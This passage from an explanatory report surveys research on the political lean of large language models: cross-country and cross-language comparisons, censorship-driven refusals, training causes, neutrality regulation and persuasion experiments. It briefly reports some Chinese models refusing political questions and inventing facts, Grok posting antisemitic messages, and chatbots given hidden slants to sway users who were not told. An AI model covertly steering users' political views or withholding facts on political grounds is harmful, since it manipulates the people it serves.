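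Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and the Chinese model InternLM 2.5 both scored 1.00, the top of the range. The lowest scores were −0.39 and −0.37, from two of Google's Gemma models, and −0.33, from China's GLM-4. Each country's models covered nearly the whole range, and Peng and colleagues found no significant link between region and partisan lean. The models they tested date from 2023 and 2024, but newer ones show a similar pattern. Country of origin made no detectable difference on the Swiss Smartvote questionnaire, and in the Swedish writing test DeepSeek's profile was close to those of Claude and Gemini.

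### A German election quiz

In *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Kurtulus and Kruspe tested ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek on Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting advice questionnaire. Each model had to agree, disagree or stay neutral on 38 statements from the 2025 federal election, 100 times per statement in German and again in English. The table shows how often a model's answer matched a party's. The AfD, or Alternative for Germany, is a right-wing populist party.

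| Party | ChatGPT, English | ChatGPT, German | DeepSeek, English | DeepSeek, German | Grok, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 58% | 84% | 39% | 63% | 66% |
| Social Democrats | 55% | 76% | 42% | 71% | 63% |
| Christian Democrats | 26% | 45% | 24% | 50% | 37% |
| AfD | 11% | 26% | 11% | 26% | 11% |

On German domestic policy, all three models, one Chinese, one from Musk's company and one from OpenAI, agreed most with the Greens or the Social Democrats and least with the AfD. In English, they matched the AfD on only about 4 of the 38 statements. The "ChatGPT" in this test was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already an old model in 2025.

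Kurtulus and Kruspe describe the lean as largely independent of language. That is true of its direction, but ChatGPT and DeepSeek matched every party more often in German. One answer can match several parties, since parties can share a position. Models chose "neutral" more often than parties did, and a neutral answer matches few parties. If ChatGPT and DeepSeek took sides more often in German, they would have matched several parties more often without changing their politics.

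Two models that often agree with the same party may still disagree with each other, because they may match it on different statements. In German, ChatGPT matched the Greens on 32 of the 38 statements and DeepSeek on 24, so the two must have given the same answer on at least 18, and possibly many more.

### Judging politicians and refusing questions

Models from different countries look much less alike in a study of named political figures. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models about 3,991 figures, using whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported. To avoid asking for an opinion, they first gave the model a plain request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, the same model then read its own description and judged what the writer probably thought of the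 person, from "very negative" to "very positive".

The sharpest contrast was between American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American models' answers were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models' answers were mostly more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models built for Arabic speakers differed most from the rest, and their answers were less positive about figures associated with equality, minority groups and human rights.

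Models from the same country differed too. Google's Gemini favoured progressive figures, while Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini. Among the Chinese models, Baidu's was closer to official Chinese positions than Alibaba's.

These comparisons cannot show how much the models have in common. Before comparing regions, Buyl and colleagues subtracted the average score for each political label, such as "equality", from every region's score. If all the models favoured egalitarian politicians, this step would remove that shared preference from the scores. Each model also rated its own description, so some differences may come from how a model reads a text rather than from what it wrote.

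Chinese models also refuse to discuss some subjects. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, usually 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the American models refused at most 2.8% of the questions, while BaiChuan refused 60%, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%.

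When the Chinese models did answer, some left out or invented facts. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models whose accuracy Pan and Xu measured.

Less capable models might refuse more and make more mistakes, so Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was the only one released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Pan and Xu think government censorship is a likely cause, but say their study cannot prove it. ChatGLM's academic origins, for instance, might also explain why it refused less.

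### The same model in another language

A single model can give noticeably different political answers in different languages. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* found that English produced some of the most libertarian-left scores on the Political Compass, especially in larger models. Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian often departed from this pattern. In Turkish, for example, the smaller Aya Expanse model scored in the authoritarian-right quadrant, while the larger one was closer to the centre but still outside the main cluster.

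The larger Aya model's answers in most languages were close together on the map, yet 53 of the 91 language pairs had statistically significant differences on the social axis, compared with 28 for the smaller model. Larger models may respond more consistently to changes in wording, which would make even small gaps between languages easier to detect, so the number of significant differences is a poor guide to their size.

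Language also affects how models rate world leaders. Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, asked eight models 39 questions about the leader of each of 197 countries, in English and Mandarin. The questions came from opinion surveys and covered matters such as approval, competence and fear. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 4, which the researchers converted to a score between −1 (unfavourable) and +1 (favourable):

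score = (average answer − 2.5)/1.5

All eight models favored democratic leaders over authoritarian ones in both languages. In English, the gap averaged 0.17. It was 0.18 for DeepSeek and 0.19 for Qwen, slightly larger than the 0.14 to 0.15 for GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Llama. At least in English, the Chinese models were no more favorable to authoritarian leaders, relative to democratic ones, than most of the American models.

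In Mandarin, the average gap fell to 0.11, partly because the models became more positive about leaders in general. Their average score rose by 0.10 for democratic leaders and 0.17 for authoritarian ones. The gap did not shrink for Gemini or Grok. Grok and Claude refused many questions, which makes their scores less reliable.

Authoritarian politicians appeared even in answers to questions that did not mention politics. When the researchers asked for role models from 222 nationalities, about 36% of the politicians named in English and 42% of those named in Mandarin were authoritarian. The models may have treated "role model" as meaning "famous person". Defining the term as someone with a positive social influence reduced the share of authoritarian figures but did not eliminate them.

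### Which matters more, language or origin?

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, separated the two influences by testing two American and two Chinese models in both languages. They combined 60 issues from news coverage, half about the United States and half about China, with 100 realistic writing requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each text by whether it was for or against the issue. The table, calculated from their published results, shows the percentage of texts mainly or only in favour minus the percentage mainly or only against.

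| Model | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +11.6 | +19.0 | −22.2 | +13.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | +3.1 | +8.0 | −27.8 | −10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −5.5 | −13.6 | −18.0 | +23.2 |
| Qwen 3 | −5.8 | −16.1 | −14.3 | +28.2 |

These figures are only a rough guide to a model's attitude towards either country. For example, the US issues include China's report on American human rights, and a text supporting that report would be critical of the United States.

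In English, all four models, including the two from China, wrote more critical texts than supportive ones on Chinese issues. In Chinese, every model except Llama wrote more supportive texts than critical ones. Switching languages changed the slant far more than switching between GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek. GPT-4o-mini's balance shifted by 36 points between the two languages, but it differed from DeepSeek's by only 4 points in English and 10 in Chinese.

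On American issues, the models' origin mattered more than the language used. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek differed by 17 points in English and 33 in Chinese, while changing the language shifted each model by about 8 points.

Lim and Röttger compared the effects of language and model origin using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of texts contain the same mix of stances and grows as the mixes become more different. Language had a slightly larger average effect than origin (0.066 compared with 0.056). *State media control influences large language models* (2026) also found that commercial models write more positively about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

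Pan and Xu found the opposite, with much larger differences between Chinese and American models than between languages. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Pan and Xu counted refusals on topics such as dissidents and protests, which a company can block in every language. Lim and Röttger scored the stance of texts the models wrote, and even Qwen refused only 5% of Chinese requests about China.

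### How far the topic explains the split

These findings could be consistent if models from different countries agreed on everyday economic and social policy but disagreed about a government's legitimacy, national history and named leaders. DeepSeek leaned the same way as its American rivals on the German quiz, and the gap in refusals shrank on Pan and Xu's less sensitive questions. Buyl and colleagues found the sharpest contrasts on dissidents and heads of state.

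But the division between the two kinds of topic has exceptions. In Lim and Röttger's test, a model's origin had a significantly stronger effect than language on fairly ordinary subjects, such as US economic policy and the American response to natural disasters. Those requests named the United States, so the models may have been reacting to the country as much as to the policy. Conversely, even when asked about named leaders, DeepSeek and Qwen preferred democratic ones by about as much as American models did when the questions were in English.

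Disagreement between models from different countries may depend more on whether a question concerns the government of a developer's own country or its main rival. Country of origin made no difference on a request about minimum wages in Switzerland, which involves neither the Chinese nor the US government. This would not explain why the Arabic-oriented models differed from the others on equality and minority rights, but those models were also much smaller than the leading chatbots. The comparison is also indirect, because the evidence for agreement and for disagreement comes mostly from different models and test formats.

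### One default, many local averages

If every chatbot had the same default position, chatbots would push countries on either side of it in opposite directions. Suppose people rate their support for a policy from 0 to 10, and every chatbot's default is 7. Three equally large countries start with averages of 4, 7 and 9, and chatbots move everyone a tenth of the way towards the default. The averages become 4.3, 7 and 8.8. The overall average hardly changes, from 6.67 to 6.70, but the gap between the highest and lowest countries shrinks from 5 points to 4.5.

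A WEIRD default could move opinion furthest in countries whose views differ most from it. Survey evidence from 2023 suggests that this means Pakistan or Ethiopia more than the Netherlands. But the relevant gap is between the default and the people who use chatbots, who may already be closer to it than their compatriots.

Answering in a local language does not necessarily bring a model closer to local values. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a multilingual model's moral judgements in several languages with surveys of the corresponding populations. The answers varied by language but did not reflect the real differences between countries, and they matched WEIRD countries best. The German and French answers in the Swiss referendum test pointed the same way.

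About half of GPT-4o-mini's texts on the 30 Chinese issues were neutral in each language, but the rest were mostly critical in English and mostly supportive in Chinese. If these texts persuaded readers, the same model would move its English-speaking and Chinese-speaking users in opposite directions.

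## Why models from rival developers agree, and what pushes them apart

Rival chatbots may share default positions because a single source, such as the public web, shaped them all, or because their developers separately made similar choices about how a chatbot should behave. The cause affects how easily the agreement could end. A company can reverse its own choices at any time, but it can't change what people have written on the web. It can only filter that text or train its model to answer differently afterward.

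### Text from the same web

Pretraining text can give a model a political lean. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, showed this with RoBERTa and GPT-2, two small models now long out of date. They continued each model's pretraining on left-wing, right-wing, and centrist or non-political text from either the news or Reddit, then gave it the Political Compass test again. The models generally moved left after training on left-wing text and right after training on right-wing text. Most shifts were far smaller than the most extreme one, in which left-wing Reddit posts took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (authoritarian) to −3.03 (libertarian).

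Training text can make rival models agree only if different developers' collections also lean the same way. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) checked this for OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose developers publish their training text. They chose these models because the models' collections do not overlap. They then used two language models to label large samples of the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

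| Text collection | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Sample requests and replies | OLMo 3, instruction training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
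| Preferred and rejected replies | OLMo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

More than 90% of documents had no clear lean, but left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection. The true imbalance may be larger, because in a check on news articles that people had already rated, the labelling system missed 41% of the left-leaning articles and 25% of the right-leaning ones.

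Ceron and colleagues also measured each collection's stance on eight policy areas, such as welfare, migration and the environment:

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents)/(supporting documents + opposing documents)

Across these areas, the stances of the four pretraining collections had an average correlation of 0.96. Collections can agree without sharing documents if they all draw heavily on the public web, just as two polls of different people in the same country get similar results. The developers' separate filters changed the strength of some stances but not their direction. Pretraining text therefore looks like a common influence on several developers' models.

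The correlation of 0.96 shows that the collections lean the same way, but it is weak evidence that they agree in finer detail. Four of the eight areas are policies that the left usually supports, such as more welfare, and most of the others are policies it usually opposes, such as restrictions on migration. Any two collections that lean left throughout will score high on the first group and low on the second, which is enough to produce a high correlation. If both scored about +0.5 on one group and −0.5 on the other, and their scores within each group varied independently, typically by 0.15, the correlation would still be about 0.92.

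Ceron and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.88 between the models' stances and those of their training text, but the same problem affects this result. They studied only English text, and because they did not alter it, they could not test whether it caused the models' answers. Feng and colleagues did alter the training text, but only for much older models.

### What later training adds

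Even without any shared text, models could become alike if each company rewarded similar answers. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine early models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with Americans' answers to 1,498 survey questions. For each question, they calculated how closely a model matched a group of people:

alignment = 1 − (distance between the two sets of answers)/(number of options − 1)

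The distance is the average number of steps answers would have to move for the two sets to match. If a group is evenly split between the first two of four options and a model always picks the second, half the answers must move one step, so the distance is 0.5 and the alignment is 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83.

OpenAI's base model davinci matched liberals and conservatives almost equally (0.774 and 0.773). Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, matched liberals better (0.721 and 0.683). AI21's j1-grande matched conservatives slightly better than liberals, while a later version trained with human feedback matched liberals slightly better. Overall, Santurkar and colleagues found that this training moved models towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. It could also remove much of the variety in human opinion. For example, text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval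 rating above 99%.

These base and tuned models may also have differed in other ways. Faulborn and colleagues made a cleaner comparison between base and instruction-trained versions of the same Llama, Falcon and Mistral models. In all three families, the base models scored close to zero and the tuned versions were clearly further left.

A base model can score near zero even if its text is not neutral, because incoherent answers also tend to average out near the centre. The smaller Llama base model looked moderately left-wing with one opening phrase and strongly right-wing with another. Instruction training may therefore reveal a lean that noise had hidden, as well as create a new one.

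There is evidence that both pretraining and instruction training contribute to the slant. Ceron and colleagues found that the base version of OLMo 3 already leaned in the same direction as the tuned versions. But the instruction-training text was the most skewed of the six collections, and its stance was significantly stronger than that of the pretraining text on five of the eight policy areas. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports that instruction training had a small or moderate effect on most questions in Llama 3.1 and OLMo, though it reversed the lean on some, such as stay-at-home parenting.

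News writing is a fairer test for base models, because they only have to continue a text. In *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News* (2024), only the articles by instruction-trained models showed a significant political shift. Instruction training therefore seems to add to a lean that is often already present.

Rival chatbots agree mostly because separate firms make similar choices. Each company selects its own sample replies and raters, but all want a polite chatbot that will not offend customers. A company that wanted a different political default could reward different answers without waiting for its rivals.

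### Larger models, clearer leans

Several studies have found a stronger left lean in larger models. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, gave open models the Wahl-O-Mat statements. They then filled an imaginary parliament in proportion to each model's agreement with five parties and calculated its average position:

position = sum of (party's position × party's seats)/total seats

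On this scale, the Left is at −1, the Social Democrats at −0.5, the Greens at 0, the Christian Democrats at 0.5 and the AfD at 1. A model that agrees with each of the first three parties on 70% of statements, the Christian Democrats on 50% and the AfD on 40% scores −0.13, or 13% to the left.

Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, averaged 9% to the left. Those with 32 billion averaged 14%, and larger ones 22%. The scale follows the parliament's seating plan, which puts the Greens in the middle, so a model that agreed only with the Greens would count as perfectly centrist. The largest models also all came from Meta, so the differences between sizes may partly reflect the developer.

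Faulborn and colleagues found that size had little effect within the Llama and Falcon families. A likely reason for the conflicting results is that larger models more consistently express whatever political lean they have learned, while near-random answers keep very small models close to the centre. Size can help explain why the leading chatbots lean more clearly than small models do, but not why they lean in the same direction.

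### Models that learn from other models

Developers can save money by training a new model on answers written by an existing one. The new model learns to reproduce those answers, including how they treat politics. Stanford's Alpaca, for example, was Meta's LLaMA with extra training on text from an OpenAI model. This directly makes the two models more alike, because one company's choices pass into another's product, and they are no longer fully separate sources.

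Researchers could measure how much a model inherits from another chatbot by training two copies of a base model on the same requests, one with replies written by people and the other with replies from a chatbot. Until they know how much models inherit this way, comparisons between developers can mislead.

Exler and colleagues compared the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with the American model S1, found a difference of only 1.8 percentage points, and concluded that origin was unlikely to matter. But both models descend from the same Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen. The 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 is Qwen with extra training on the output of DeepSeek's largest model, and S1's developers also started from Qwen.

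Chinese and Western models were also similar in the Swiss questionnaire and the Swedish writing test, so the finding does not depend on this one comparison.

### Does Chinese agreement rule out the web?

Chinese developers, like Western ones, train their models on large amounts of English web text, often from the same public crawls, which could help explain why the models agree. Models may not need to share the same pages to agree, since the collections that Ceron and colleagues examined leaned the same way without overlapping. However, that study did not include Chinese models or Chinese text.

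Differences between languages also fit the idea that training text matters. When Lim and Röttger switched from English to Chinese, both American and Chinese models became more favourable on Chinese issues. One would expect this if the models learned about China from different texts in each language, although their later training may also have differed by language.

Agreement between models from different countries does not prove that training on web text is the cause. Chinese companies may have adopted ideas of a good answer similar to those of Western companies, or trained their models on Western chatbots' output. If several of these causes operate together, accounting for one will not remove the effects of the others.

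### Sudden changes during the 2024 election

Rival models might also change together if their developers reacted to the same events. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. Eight of the models had no internet access, so news could affect their answers only if a developer updated the models.

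The researchers converted each answer into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning and wording. They then measured how far it was from the same model's average answer to that question:

distance = 1 − cosine of the angle between the two lists

On 3 September, answers from several Claude and GPT models changed slightly but abruptly, and stayed changed, while Gemini's did not. For instance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still declined to predict how men and women would vote, but its answers now opened with an apology.

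Cen and colleagues could not identify the cause. They suggest that events such as debates may sometimes prompt developers to update their systems, but a joint political response is an unlikely explanation here. The researchers had requested a fixed version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dated 20 June, which should not have changed. The Perplexity model in the study also changed on 3 September, so a change to the researchers' own software that day might have affected their requests to several companies. A later shift, on 2 October, coincided with an OpenAI update and appeared only in GPT-4o.

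The distance measure responds to any change in wording, political or not, so detecting a coordinated move left or right would require a separate test of the answers' slant. The examples from September show no such move.

### Must harmless and honest models lean left?

Some similarity may follow from what developers want their models to do. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* argues that a left lean is unavoidable in a model trained to be harmless and honest. The argument has three steps:

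1. In practice, developers treat a harmless model as one that avoids hate speech, discrimination and exclusion. These aims reflect concerns about harm and fairness, which psychologists associate especially with liberals. Developers' guidelines give no comparable weight to loyalty, authority or tradition, which matter more to conservatives.
2. An honest model follows expert consensus. This brings it into conflict with claims such as the denial of climate change, which are more common on the far right. The paper cites an experiment by Fulay and colleagues in which training models to be more truthful increased their left lean.
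3. A developer who removed the lean would therefore have to make the model less harmless or less honest.

If this is right, the companies agree because they have separately adopted the same goals, and their critics are in effect asking for worse behaviour.

One objection is that "harmless" leaves most political disputes open. Opponents of the death penalty want to prevent the execution of innocent people, while supporters want to protect future victims, so someone has to decide which harms count and how much. Chinese rules also require developers to prevent harmful output, but they count content that threatens the authority of the state as harmful. The same goal can lead chatbots to give quite different answers about dissidents.

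Differences between leading models also count against the claim that the lean is unavoidable. In The Washington Post's test, Gemini usually gave both sides, while GPT-5.5 mostly gave only the left's side. Google and OpenAI both train their models to be harmless and honest, so those goals cannot explain the difference. Presenting both sides also doesn't obviously make Gemini more harmful.

The paper's evidence about the left and right is also selective. It lists studies that link left-wing governments to lower inequality and less military spending, and conservatives to more rigid thinking. It does not weigh these findings against the harms that conservatives attribute to left-wing policies, such as slower growth. Even if left-wing governments produced better results on average, the left's position on a particular issue could still be more harmful than the right's.

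Finally, the paper cites Faulborn and colleagues in assuming that the lean mainly enters after pretraining. But Ceron and colleagues found left-leaning text and base models, which makes this less likely. Despite these objections, developers' goals probably make some left-leaning answers more likely, particularly about discrimination, but they do not determine a model's position on every issue.

### When agreement follows the evidence

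A simpler defence of the chatbots is that they agree because they are right. The evidence that human activity is warming the climate is overwhelming, so rival models give that answer. Agreement on a settled fact like this is not a fault, even if one party's voters accept the fact more readily than the other's.

This defence covers only part of politics. Research can test whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, but deciding how many lost jobs to accept in exchange for better pay depends on values. Evidence about deterrence matters to the death penalty debate, but it cannot settle whether a murderer deserves to die. If rival models favour the same trade-off, something besides the facts must have produced that preference. Accurate answers do not always support left-wing positions, either. Most economists doubt that rent control makes cities more affordable, although many left-wing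 parties support it.

Comparing a model's answers in different languages is one way to test the defence. The facts about China are the same in English and Chinese, yet GPT-4o-mini's texts on Chinese issues leaned in opposite directions in the two languages. Something other than the evidence must have influenced at least one set of texts.

### Building a different lean on purpose

Developers can also push models apart deliberately. Ceron and colleagues cite earlier work in which extra training made models slightly less left-leaning. They also cite other researchers who found that changing a model's politics in one language affected its answers in others, so a developer might not have to repeat the work in each language.

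A developer's intentions are a poor guide to its model's political slant. Meta acknowledged that leading models had historically leaned left and said it wanted to remove bias from its own. But Llama 4 was further left than its predecessors in Azzopardi and Moshfeghi's essay test. Gab's supposedly conservative Arya scored far right on a quiz but leaned left in the Post's test. A partisan instruction may affect a model's answers about its own opinions more than its explanations of issues.

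Among the large developers, xAI has tried hardest to be different, presenting Grok as an "anti-woke" alternative. One method is to change Grok's standing instructions, which takes effect immediately, without retraining. In July 2025, xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok had posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, and xAI removed the instruction.

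Grok's place to the right of its rivals in several tests suggests that a determined company can partly overcome the shared causes.

Other companies have tried to measure slant and reduce it. OpenAI's evaluation, published in October 2025, tests for five faults: stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, amplifying a user's slanted language, dismissing a user's viewpoint, and refusing political questions without good reason. Anthropic's even-handedness test, published the following month, uses pairs of requests from opposing political sides and compares how helpful the replies are. On Anthropic's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and two Claude models scored between 94% and 97%, compared with 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

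A chatbot can be even-handed in Anthropic's sense and still have a political slant by default. For example, it can write equally good essays for and against the death penalty but recommend abolition when the user has not chosen a side. Two models with the same even-handedness score may therefore influence an undecided user differently.

### One neutrality standard for every developer

American officials have begun to define neutrality themselves. President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" told federal agencies to buy only truthful and ideologically neutral language models. The order applies to government purchases, but a company that wants federal contracts may find it easier to build one model for all its customers.

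The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, went further in July 2026. It proposed a policy statement under which companies that distort their models' output for undisclosed ideological reasons could be deceiving consumers (FTC, 2026). Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, report that such distortion might include training chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses. Under the inevitability argument, that same training is part of making a model harmless.

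The draft links accurate predictions and good decisions to the absence of undisclosed ideological bias, in a passage quoted by the policy group TechFreedom (2026). That reasoning suits questions with correct answers, but for value questions someone must first decide what an undistorted answer would be. The digital rights group EFF (2026) objects that the proposal would give the FTC this role, in violation of the First Amendment, and that its vague wording would make it easier for officials to improperly pressure companies.

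A single neutrality standard could reduce the existing lean but give every model the same new one. Suppose six models sit at −4, −3, −3, −2, −1 and +1, where zero is the average citizen and negative numbers are to the left. Their average is −2. A regulator then requires every model to score zero on an official test, but the test's zero is one point to the right of the average citizen. If all the developers comply exactly, all six models will be at +1. The average tilt will be half as large, but users will no longer be able to avoid it by switching models. If a new government moves the test's zero, all six models will move with it.

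Such an error is plausible because the AI judges in *PoliticsBench* scored even a deliberately balanced answer as left of centre. Developers who trained their models to score zero with those judges would all be correcting for a lean that was partly the judges' own. National standards could also make models more alike within each country while increasing the differences between countries.

Requiring companies to disclose their models' aims would allow more variety. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) accepts that a company may be able to avoid deceiving users by describing its model's aims truthfully. Openly conservative and openly progressive chatbots could then both be lawful. But if most companies thought a political label would drive away customers, they might still converge on whatever the FTC accepted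 as neutral.

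## Experiments on whether slanted chatbots change users' views

A slant shared by every chatbot can move public opinion only if people change their minds after reading the answers. Researchers test this by having volunteers discuss politics with a chatbot and comparing their opinions with those of people who did something else. The result depends heavily on the chatbot's instructions. In many experiments, researchers tell the chatbot to argue for one side, which shows how persuasive it can be. Far fewer experiments measure the effect of the default answers that ordinary users get.

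### Default answers about Biden and Trump

For *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) recruited 935 registered American voters when Joe Biden was still expected to face Donald Trump in the presidential election. Of the 935, 695 had a five-exchange conversation with a model from one of three developers, chosen at random. The researchers told the models to discuss the candidates' policies, but not to persuade anyone. The other 240 formed the control group and wrote down their own thoughts on political questions, since writing alone might change someone's mind. Everyone divided 100 points between Biden and Trump before and after the task.

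All three models favoured Biden, even when they talked to Trump supporters. Average support for Biden among their users rose from 50.8 to 52.4 points. The table shows the change for each model.

| Model | Effect on support for Biden, compared with the control group | Trump supporters, before and after | Undecided voters, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | +1.7 | 9.1 → 12.6 | 50 → 52.6 |
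| GPT-4 Turbo | +2.3 | 8.2 → 11.5 | No significant change |
| Llama 3 70B | +1.5 | 6.8 → 7.6 | 50 → 57.0 |

The three effects in the second column are too similar to distinguish with a sample of this size. Someone who switched between these models would have been pushed in the same direction by about the same amount.

Biden's lead among these voters grew by 3.9 percentage points, from 0.7 to 4.6, while his average support rose by 1.6 points. Most of the difference arises because each point Biden gained was also a point Trump lost, so a 1.6-point rise in support adds 3.2 points to the lead. The rest arises because Potter and colleagues counted an undecided person who moved from 50 to 51 points as a whole vote for Biden, and about 24% of undecided voters moved to Biden.

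Trump supporters' average support for Biden rose from 8.1 to 10.6, while Biden supporters' average stayed at 93.1, partly because many had already given Biden all 100 points. The gap between the two groups therefore shrank from 85 points to 82.5. Some Trump supporters reacted against the chatbot and ended up supporting Trump more firmly, but too few to reverse the group's average shift toward Biden.

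Potter and colleagues measured opinions right after the conversation, so the effect may have faded later. They also chose the topic of conversation, and people who never ask a chatbot about the candidates would not receive this push.

### Newer models and no detectable effect

A larger experiment with newer models found no such effect. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025, since updated with 2026 models), Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 1,523 Americans about gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, participants either answered a yes-or-no question about a policy right away or first discussed it with a chatbot for three minutes. The researchers picked the models that leaned furthest left and right on that topic. On gun control, for example, the conservative-leaning models included Grok 4.3 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, and the liberal-leaning ones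 included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o.

Some chatbots were told to argue for their side, and others only to stay on topic and behave naturally. In the natural conversations, the estimated shift towards the model's position was −0.2 percentage points, which is statistically no different from zero. Instructions to argue raised the shift by 10.6 points, while a chatbot told to present both sides had no detectable effect.

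The main comparison is between conservative-leaning and liberal-leaning models, so it would not show a push common to all of them. But Aldahoul and colleagues also compared users of each kind of model with a baseline group of people who had no chat or a balanced one. Both sets of users chose the conservative answer about as often as the baseline group did, so there was no sign of a shared push to the left.

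The study could still have missed a small effect. Judging by how it converts its other results into percentage points, its margin of error allows for a leftward shift of nearly 2 points. Potter and colleagues found effects of about that size, although on a different scale. Their models also had to discuss two candidates and clearly favoured one, while a natural chat about a policy may often favour neither side.

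Chatbots often give neutral answers to real users' political questions too. Aldahoul and colleagues put questions from 1,019 real ChatGPT conversations to five newer models and had three AI judges rate the replies. The judges rated between 64% and 80% of replies as neutral, depending on the model. Liberal replies outnumbered conservative ones for all five models, by 7 percentage points for Grok and 24 for Mistral. By default, then, these models lean left on average, but a typical answer gives most users no political push.

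Experiments of this size cannot show whether defaults have the tiny effects that would matter across millions of people. If opinion on a yes-or-no question is evenly split, researchers need about 39,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point shift at the usual level of significance. To detect a shift of a tenth of a point, they need almost 4 million in each group. Asking for people's opinions beforehand can reduce these numbers several-fold, but most researchers still couldn't run a study large enough to detect the smaller shift.

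### Slanted chatbots whose users were not told

Other experiments give a chatbot a strong slant without telling the user. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats for *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. Each person talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral (control) version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, created by adding hidden text to every message.

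The first task was about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. On topics that conservatives usually support, the liberal chatbot cut the odds of a more conservative shift by over half compared with the neutral one. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative chatbot roughly quadrupled those odds. Both effects appeared among members of both parties.

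The liberal chatbot had no extra effect on the liberal topics, because the neutral one had already moved both Democrats and Republicans to the left. This hints that even a chatbot without an assigned slant can push people in one direction. But the experiment had no group that learned about the topics in another way, so the information itself may have caused the shift.

In the second task, participants acted as mayor and divided money among four services, then discussed the split with the chatbot and revised it. The table shows how participants changed their budgets, in percentage points of the total, after talking to a chatbot slanted toward the opposing side.

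| Participants and chatbot | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans, liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

All eight changes were in the direction of the chatbot's slant, though only four differed significantly from the changes in the neutral group. The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different things, with the conservative version, for instance, talking more about security. Fisher and colleagues measured only immediate effects, and their slanted chatbots were far more partisan than the default chatbots people normally encounter.

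A chatbot can also influence people by finishing their sentences. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided, while the others saw suggestions from a version of GPT-3 that the researchers had set up to praise or criticise social media.

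In a survey afterwards, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group, a shift of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. People wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves, so they did not simply accept whatever the assistant suggested.

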